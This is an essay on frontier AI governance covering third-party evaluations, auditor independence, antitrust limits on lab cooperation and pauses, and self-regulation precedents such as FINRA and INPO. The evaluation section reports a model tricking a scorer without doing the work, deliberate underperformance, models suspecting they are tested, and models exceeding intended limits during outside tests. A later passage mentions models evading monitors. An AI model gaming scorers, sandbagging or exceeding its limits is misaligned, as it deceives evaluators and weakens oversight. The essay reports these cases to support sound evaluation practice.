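Even an auditor with excellent access can misread a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) offers advice on avoiding this, based on the company's experience with outside evaluators. It distinguishes three claims that a test might support: that a model has a certain ability, that its safeguards can resist a certain attack, or that it outperforms another model under the same conditions. Each claim needs a different set-up. A fair comparison gives every model the same tools and budget, while a test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent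 could carry out.

The result of a capability test can depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. When AISI raised the limit in its simulated networks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by as much as 59 per cent and was still rising. A tester who stopped at 10 million and declared the model harmless would have overlooked how much the token limit was holding it back. OpenAI wants testers in that position to describe their result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

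A high score can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. In some of its successful attempts, the model had tricked the scorer without doing the work, and excluding those attempts cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Models can also score too low because they refuse a task or deliberately do badly. Apollo Research found no sign that GPT-5.5 underperformed on purpose, but in 52 per cent of the samples designed to tempt it to do so, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

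In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the exact system, the budget and the checks they made for distortions in the results. The company has an interest in how others test its models, and it also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from them. That advice mostly works against the company's interest, since stronger tests tend to reveal more dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. The playbook covers only models and their safeguards, so an auditor would need other methods to check how well a lab protects its model weights.

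### Who pays the auditors, and who is qualified?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace that auditor after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings against auditors depending on a few large clients. They recommend that payment never depend on the result, that auditors disclose financial ties, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits.

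A limit on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client would be difficult to apply. Other professions often question a firm's independence once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 per cent, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. The auditor would have to find other work, or the limit would have to be higher.

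METR avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment for its assessments, but it does accept free access to models and tokens, which a company could withdraw if it disliked the findings. Insurers could pay instead. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they should want accurate audits, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a stolen model harms people whom the policy doesn't cover, the insurer has little reason to care. A levy on all developers, paid into an independently run fund, would do more to separate the auditor from the client, but it would need a law or the agreement of every developer. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

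Qualified people are also scarce. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The shortage already weakens the EU Code's requirement for outside evaluations, which applies only if a developer can find qualified assessors. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for AI companies and still own shares in them.

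The shortage is less severe for security than for AI safety overall. Ordinary security auditors and professional hackers are plentiful, and leading developers already hire them, but these specialists usually lack experience with threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest mixed teams under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the client and takes responsibility for the whole report. They would also train academic researchers and create an accreditation scheme. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI reportedly intends to create one too.

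Even a qualified auditor may turn down a risky job if an unhappy client could sue. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. That protection would have to be narrow, or a careless auditor could use it to escape blame for a worthless report.

### Keeping audits from helping thieves

Every audit team with access to a lab's secrets is another target for thieves. If a lab brings in five specialist firms, a spy can bribe or hack someone at any of them, and the smallest may have much weaker security than the lab. Outside testing can also go wrong without a thief. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at AISI and Irregular, and promised to review its approach to outside testing.

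The usual precaution is to give each auditor only the access their job requires. One team might inspect the storage system while another reads the incident reports, and neither would take copies away. This limits what a single leak can reveal, but it also makes auditors more likely to miss a problem that shows up only when both sets of findings are compared. The lead auditor has to see enough to make that comparison, and is therefore the most attractive person to bribe.

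Technology may eventually ease this trade-off. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other. So far they have used it only on small, non-commercial systems. For most security questions, it is more practical today for evaluators to work at the lab under supervision.

An auditor's findings can be as dangerous as the auditor's access. If an auditor announces that a named lab's second approver never checks requests, a thief knows which employee to impersonate. A sensible arrangement would keep the details private while the lab fixes the problem, but set a deadline after which the public learns at least that the lab failed and in what area. Without a deadline, a company could call any embarrassing finding a security secret and hide it indefinitely.

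Someone also has to check what the company removes from a published report. Brundage and colleagues say that METR has done this at least once, when it read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. They propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration.

### What could follow a failed audit

A failed audit can lead to several consequences, and private organisations can impose most of them.

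| Consequence | Does it need a government? | When it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the failure | No | Nobody who matters to the company reacts |
| Loss of certification | No | Nobody requires the certificate |
| Loss of customers | No, though governments are customers too | The developer sells little, or customers have no good alternative |
| Loss of insurance | Usually not, though regulators often have to approve new exclusions | The developer can operate without cover |
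| Fine or order to stop | Yes | The fine is smaller than the money saved |

Publication is the easiest of these, and outsiders already use a form of it when they grade companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so poor grades evidently don't lead every company to improve. An auditor's finding might carry more weight, since a company can't dismiss it as the opinion of someone without inside access.

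A certificate becomes valuable when buyers and insurers ask for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Governments could often do this as customers, without regulating the whole industry. Some developers would escape this pressure. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has few customers to lose because it does not prioritise selling products.

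Insurers could charge more for an unaudited model or refuse to cover it. Some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether, which leaves developers to pay for that harm themselves but doesn't force them to improve their security. The threat of losing cover would be stronger if governments bought only from developers with explicit cover for AI risks, as the paper recommends.

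The less likely auditors are to catch a failure, the larger the penalty has to be. In the earlier example where security costs each lab 45, a lab that believes its rival is unsecured invests only if the penalty exceeds 21. If auditors catch half of all failures, the penalty has to exceed 42 to have the same effect. California's maximum of $1 million per violation looks small for this purpose, since it is about the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit, not counting any improvements the company has to make.

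Companies could sign contracts, enforceable in court, to pay a penalty if they fail to meet the standard, but a developer that expects to fail won't sign. Only a government can compel such a developer to admit auditors, as Illinois law will from 2028, or order it to stop using an insecure system.

Governments may also have to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The non-profit would inspect audits, perhaps by having a second team repeat some of them, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A private body could do much of this for auditors who agreed to join, but it would need legal authority to fine them or bar them from legally required audits.

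## Does competition law allow rivals to agree on security?

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, lets rivals cooperate on most security matters. Developers can generally warn each other about attacks and agree on a common minimum for protecting model weights. They take a greater legal risk if they jointly refuse to do business with a company that ignores the minimum, and the greatest risk if they agree to delay a model. Existing laws and official statements give some protection to the safer kinds of cooperation, but almost none to an agreed delay.

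### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would ban almost any contract. A company that promises its goods to one customer, for example, can't sell them to another. Courts have two main tests for deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

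Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price. He explains that a court could condemn the agreement even if the labs wanted the money for safety research.

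Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger first has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can reply that it also benefits competition, such as by improving a product. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that delays a model on its own doesn't violate it, even if it hopes others will follow. Courts also don't infer an agreement just because several companies behave alike. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing. If one chief executive says "we'll wait if you will" and another says yes, that may be enough.

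The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private parties can recover three times their losses. A sympathetic administration therefore can't remove the risk by promising not to sue. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google already face the September lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow their development.

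### Sharing the signs of an attack

Suppose an intruder tries to reach Anthropic's model weights, and Anthropic sends OpenAI and Google the internet addresses and software that the intruder used. This helps all three protect themselves without revealing what any of them plans to sell or charge. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would have few grounds to object.

Other information in the same message could create legal risk. Competitors who know each other's future prices, product plans or customers can avoid competing without making an explicit deal. A warning that an unreleased model can break into company networks is useful for security, but it also gives rivals an idea of how advanced the model is. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows such warnings, though they are legally riskier than reports of intruders or jailbreaks. The sender can reduce the risk by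 leaving out the release date and price, and the recipients can keep the report among security staff, away from colleagues who plan products.

### A common minimum for protecting weights

Suppose the developers agree that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights. Each company would still set its own prices and decide what to build, and customers would get a more secure product. The rule of reason would normally also apply to this agreement.

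The most likely challenger is a smaller competitor. Cohere, for example, has accused the leading labs of forming a cartel. A standard that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The smaller company could argue that a less restrictive standard would have worked as well, perhaps one that covers only the most capable models or accepts cheaper measures with the same effect. Letting companies substitute their own measures, as the EU Code does, would therefore make a standard easier to defend in court, as well as helping in practice.

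Companies have misused safety standards before. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a safety code for boilers, and an executive of one manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted it. He helped produce a letter implying that a competitor's new device violated the code, and the manufacturer's sales staff used the letter to discourage the competitor's customers from buying the device. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI standards body would face a similar danger if one developer's employees could rule on whether another developer complied.

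### Refusing to deal with companies that do not comply

If a developer ignores the standard, members of the standards body might want to punish it by refusing to do business with it. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers and suppliers. But when competitors jointly refuse to deal with a company, that is a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn *per se*, meaning without examining its actual effect on competition.

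Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers while building their own models. If the three agreed to cut off any lab that failed a security audit, they could drive a competitor out of the market. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. But it allowed for *per se* treatment when a group has market power or exclusive access to something that competitors need. Large-scale computing power might well qualify.

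An earlier case, *Radiant Burners* (1961), is even closer. A gas industry association refused to approve a manufacturer's heater, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer sued, saying that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced the decision. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead.

Narrower refusals are easier to defend. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could reasonably decline to send working jailbreaks to a company that can't store them safely, because the refusal protects the information they are sharing. If a standards body wants broader penalties, it would do better to publish which companies have passed an audit and let each cloud provider, customer and insurer decide for itself how to respond. This makes enforcement weaker, since a lab that fails the audit can still get computing power if one cloud provider is willing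 to supply it.

### Agreeing to delay a model

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Later that month, Felstead (2026) considered whether developers could lawfully agree to do so. An agreement to hold back products is, on its face, a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal *per se*.

Felstead applied competition law to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk varies greatly between them.

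| Version | What each developer promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing. Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To stop when its own or another party's model fails | High, with a real chance of *per se* condemnation |
| Common auditor | The same, but in a separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | Still substantial, though the case for the rule of reason is better |
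| Legal requirement | Nothing to the other developers. Each obeys the law | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A firm commitment, a duty to notify other developers, inspections and penalties would make a pause credible, but they would also help a challenger prove an illegal agreement. Expensive security measures may need the same kind of enforcement. Even a public offer to pause if others do carries some risk, because the FTC has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition under a separate law.

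A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Only benefits to competition count, and the engineers were arguing that competition was dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation.

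The ruling is less of a threat to an ordinary security standard, even one that sometimes causes a delay. Suppose a standard requires a developer to encrypt a model's weights before release. That improves what customers get, and a company that finishes early can release early, whatever its rivals are doing. Under the pausing agreement, a company that had done everything right would still have to keep its product from customers because another company's model failed a test.

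OpenAI's November proposal for industry-wide capability limits has features of both, since a developer could exceed each limit by showing adequate safeguards. Much would depend on who judged the safeguards, because competitors would have an obvious reason to reject them.

### What the existing protections cover

Four existing protections bear on these cases, and they are most useful for the kind of cooperation that was already fairly safe.

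| Protection | Signs of an attack | Common minimum | Joint refusal to deal | Agreed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 agency statement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Yes, while in force | Only the exchange of defensive measures | No | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Partly, as joint research | Partly | No | No |
| Business review letter | On request | On request | On request, but approval is doubtful | On request, but approval is doubtful |

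In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not hinder legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement explains how the two agencies assess such sharing, but it doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs.

The 2015 act is stronger because it contains an actual exemption from antitrust law. It lets private companies exchange defensive measures or signs of a cyber threat for cybersecurity purposes, and help each other investigate a threat. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans. The act also doesn't count a breach of consumer terms of service alone as a threat, so the exemption may not cover some of the companies' pooled work on distillation.

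Congress wrote the act with attacks on computer systems in mind. It clearly covers information about a stolen password, but less clearly covers a warning that a model has learned to evade its monitors or can help someone make a pathogen. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that safety research already falls within the act, but thinks an explicit exemption would be wiser.

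The act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it, and in mid-November 2026 it was again close to expiring. A company that wants to rely on it needs to check whether Congress has renewed it. Developers could still share threat information without the act, but they would again have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful challenger can recover only its actual losses, rather than three times that amount. The participants may recover their legal fees if they win.

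Two labs that design a security test together could probably use this law. Felstead notes that it protects people who make or carry out a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. The law also does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, which makes it a poor fit for an agreement to pause.

The 2004 extension covers only standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced, with due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. A body controlled by three large developers might not qualify unless it gave others a real say. The extension also protects only the body itself, so a member company could still owe triple damages for what it did there.

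Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a plan. At best, the department replies that it does not presently intend to challenge the plan. It can also decline to state its intentions, or say that it might sue. A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs or states, and the department can change its mind. Still, the procedure would suit a common security standard, because the companies would have to describe exactly what they meant to do. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions.

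### European Union law

The EU's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement is exempt if the companies can prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

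The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is on fair terms and nobody has to comply with it. A binding security minimum would not meet the last condition, so it would need a closer look.

European law may be somewhat more open to agreements that remove products from sale. In 1999 the Commission allowed most of Europe's washing-machine makers to agree to stop making their least efficient machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. Unlike that agreement, a pause would hold back the best products. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that Europe's top competition official would be hard to persuade that less competition makes AI safer.

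### Does legal uncertainty deter useful cooperation?

Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but argues that companies may avoid it anyway. Suppose an arrangement to share information is worth $20 million to a developer, and its lawyers see a 1 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit over $1 billion in damage. With triple damages, the expected cost is $30 million, so the developer stays out even if the arrangement would be worth far more to the public. If the developer owed only the actual damage, the expected cost would be $10 million and it would join.

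There is little direct evidence of how often antitrust concerns deter cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024, which suggests that its lawyers were at least concerned. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. The Frontier Model Forum's members did sign their information-sharing agreement, though it took about a year. Legal uncertainty has probably slowed and narrowed cooperation without preventing it.

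Among other remedies, Felstead proposes that Congress pass an exemption for AI risks, modelled on the 2015 act. Felstead favours a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would protect exchanges of information and assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. This seems a sensible compromise, since companies could share a warning without fear of damages but couldn't use the exemption to keep a harmful arrangement going.

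He would also amend the research act to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. This proposal is more ambitious because someone would have to decide when a danger was serious enough to justify a pause and when it had passed. Companies that were behind would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

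The agencies could act without Congress by replacing their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market, or for research projects with at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that either would help the leading AI labs, so he wants new guidelines to mention AI safety explicitly. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation among labs.

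### The dispute over an exemption

The question became a public dispute in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Three days later, according to Claims Journal, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety.

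The two statements are compatible if they refer to different kinds of cooperation. Lehane is right about sharing threat information and probably right about a well-designed security standard. Amodei's concern makes sense for limits on the pace of development, which come much closer to an agreed pause. OpenAI proposed its own industry-wide limits more than two months after Lehane spoke, so his answer may not cover that proposal.

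Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, also thinks the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on the same day as Lehane. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he may well be willing to issue new guidance even if he opposes an exemption.

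The administration has since been no more receptive. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360 also reports that a top US official was more cautious about safety cooperation in general, saying enforcers needed to hear more before deciding whether it was a problem.

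Congress has considered a much narrower measure, a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The bill would fill the main gap in the 2015 act without permitting a joint delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, and no exemption appears to have become law by early December.

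The main argument against an exemption is that companies would use safety as cover for collusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all. That expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

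This is a strong argument against a broad exemption but a weaker one against the Banks–Schiff approach. Exchanging intruders' internet addresses would do little to help two labs collude. The risk is greater with information about loss of control, because a detailed account of how a model misbehaved could reveal how its developer trains models and what it plans to release next. An exemption could exclude information about prices, customers and release plans, as the 2015 act largely does, and still allow the agencies to go to court.

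A law that applies to every developer is the safer route to a pause. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that Congress was about to act. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily and alone. Antitrust law allows this, and a rival may follow the example, provided that neither company asks the other for a promise.

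## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Self-regulation has worked best where companies could not easily opt out and a government agency was ready to intervene. American nuclear operators set up the most admired system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The chemical industry's self-regulation programme ran for more than a decade without compulsory outside checks or serious penalties, and its members cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. The table compares these two with the arrangements for American stockbrokers and for businesses that handle payment cards.

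| | Stockbrokers (FINRA) | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Payment cards | Chemicals (Responsible Care) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | The 1929 crash and the laws that followed | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Card theft, and separate rules from each card network | The Bhopal gas leak, 1984 |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with a government agency's approval | INPO, under a board of utility executives | A council run by the card networks | The industry's trade association |
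| Who pays | Brokers, through fees | Utilities, according to how many reactors they own | Shops and payment companies pay for their own compliance | Member companies |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Approved assessors for large companies, self-assessment for most others | The companies themselves at first, outside certifiers from 2005 |
| Heaviest penalty | A permanent ban from the business | Loss of insurance, or a report to the government regulator | Loss of the right to accept cards | Expulsion from the association |

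### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It took its present form in 2007, when the New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' association merged their regulatory arms, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*. Several proposals for AI, including the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, use FINRA as a model.

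Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every brokerage firm and registered representative must belong to FINRA to trade securities. At the end of 2024, FINRA oversaw 3,249 firms and 634,508 representatives, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*. FINRA can fine firms and representatives, make them repay customers, suspend them or ban them permanently. They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

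FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker (FINRA, *Serving Investors and Members*, 2024). The SEC reviews FINRA's rules. A minor change takes effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Larger changes need public comment and approval in advance, which often takes a few months.

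The SEC also inspects FINRA itself. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes that began in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In fiscal 2023 the SEC found no problem serious enough to show whether FINRA makes important corrections on time. But the SEC withheld the detailed findings, so the public can't tell how reassuring that is.

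This supervision has not prevented some embarrassing failures. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for overseeing those dealers, and the SEC responded by requiring it to have more public representation in its governance. Bernie Madoff ran his enormous fraud from a member firm, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards.

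Hester Peirce, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, argued in 2015 that FINRA's monopoly shields it from close oversight. Critics on both the left and the right have since suggested folding it into the SEC, according to PIABA's *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*. It is hard to say whether that would protect investors better, because every broker has to belong to FINRA and researchers have no similar group of non-members for comparison.

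### Nuclear operators

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island persuaded nuclear utilities that an accident at any one plant could threaten them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), the classic account of their response, draws on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had operated in isolation. A presidential commission advised the industry to police itself as well as obey stricter government rules, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

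The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its report chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected each of 66 American sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching people work.

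INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. About 40 per cent of plants got a 1, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president read out the grades to the 26 utility chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why immediately.

The industry's mutual insurer also charged utilities less for plants with top grades. It required its customers to belong to INPO, which no utility had ever left, or to show that they had equivalent oversight.

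Even so, embarrassment and insurance were not always enough. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections and meetings, but the problems continued until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered a shutdown in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

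The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) suggests such influence was unusual, since NRC staff could not name a case in which they had used an INPO evaluation in their own oversight. The NRC carried out its own inspections and had legal powers that INPO lacked.

American nuclear plants became much safer in the decades after INPO's founding. By 2010, collective radiation accident rates were a sixth of their 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns were much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and as with FINRA, there are no similar plants outside the system to compare them with.

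INPO's effectiveness depended partly on confidentiality, which kept some information from the public. INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make utilities defensive and less candid. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended issuing the notices anyway, a sensible compromise that would have told the public about hazards while keeping the inspections confidential.

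### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is the closest of the four to a security standard for AI developers. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks once each had their own security rules for businesses that handled card numbers. They agreed on a common standard in 2004, and in 2006 five networks founded a council to maintain it. Shops and banks can comment on the rules, but the networks control the council.

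The networks enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. A network can charge a bank when a shop whose payments the bank processes breaks the rules, and the bank passes the charge on to the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's card payments, which few shops could survive. The largest shops need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by an approved firm that they choose and pay. Most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

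This gave a huge number of businesses a reason to take security seriously without a new law or regulator. But businesses that passed an assessment have not always been secure. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor, passed one in 2008, the same year thieves stole data on more than 100 million cards from it. The retailer Target was certified in September 2013 and lost about 40 million card numbers that November and December.

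Visa said after the Heartland theft that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of a breach. That may be true, since a company can easily fall out of compliance after an assessor leaves. But if investigators always find a violation after a theft, customers can learn little from a certificate beforehand. Certification may even help the card networks more than the shops, because a violation lets the networks recover losses from the breached company. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle claims by banks that issued Visa cards.

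The comparison with AI has another weakness. Visa and Mastercard compete with each other, but they wrote most of these rules for shops, which they don't compete with. A frontier AI standard would mostly bind the companies that wrote it. The card system is a better model for the rules that developers impose on their contractors and data-centre operators.

### Chemical makers

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. The Canadian industry had already created a programme called Responsible Care, and the American trade association adopted it in 1989 as a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with more than 100 recommended practices, but companies set their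 own targets. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much.

Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by 2000, when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, tested whether the programme worked. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because competition law limited joint penalties.

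King and Lenox used a government database in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated the emissions *E*\* to expect from a factory with *s* employees:

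*E*\* = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

A factory that emitted more than *E*\* was dirty for its size and branch of industry. King and Lenox averaged the difference between actual emissions and *E*\* across each company's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than was typical for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. By this measure, members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period.

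The result is less certain than it sounds because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of finding an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990. The safest conclusion is that nothing in the data suggests membership made companies improve faster.

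Later research supports the pessimistic reading for pollution but not for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies' choice to join. It estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar factories outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 factories, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different method also showed a reduction, but it was less than a quarter as large.

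Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because accidents hurt the company that has them. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Responsible Care shared good safety practices among companies that already had reasons to use them, but it had much less power to make companies act against their interests.

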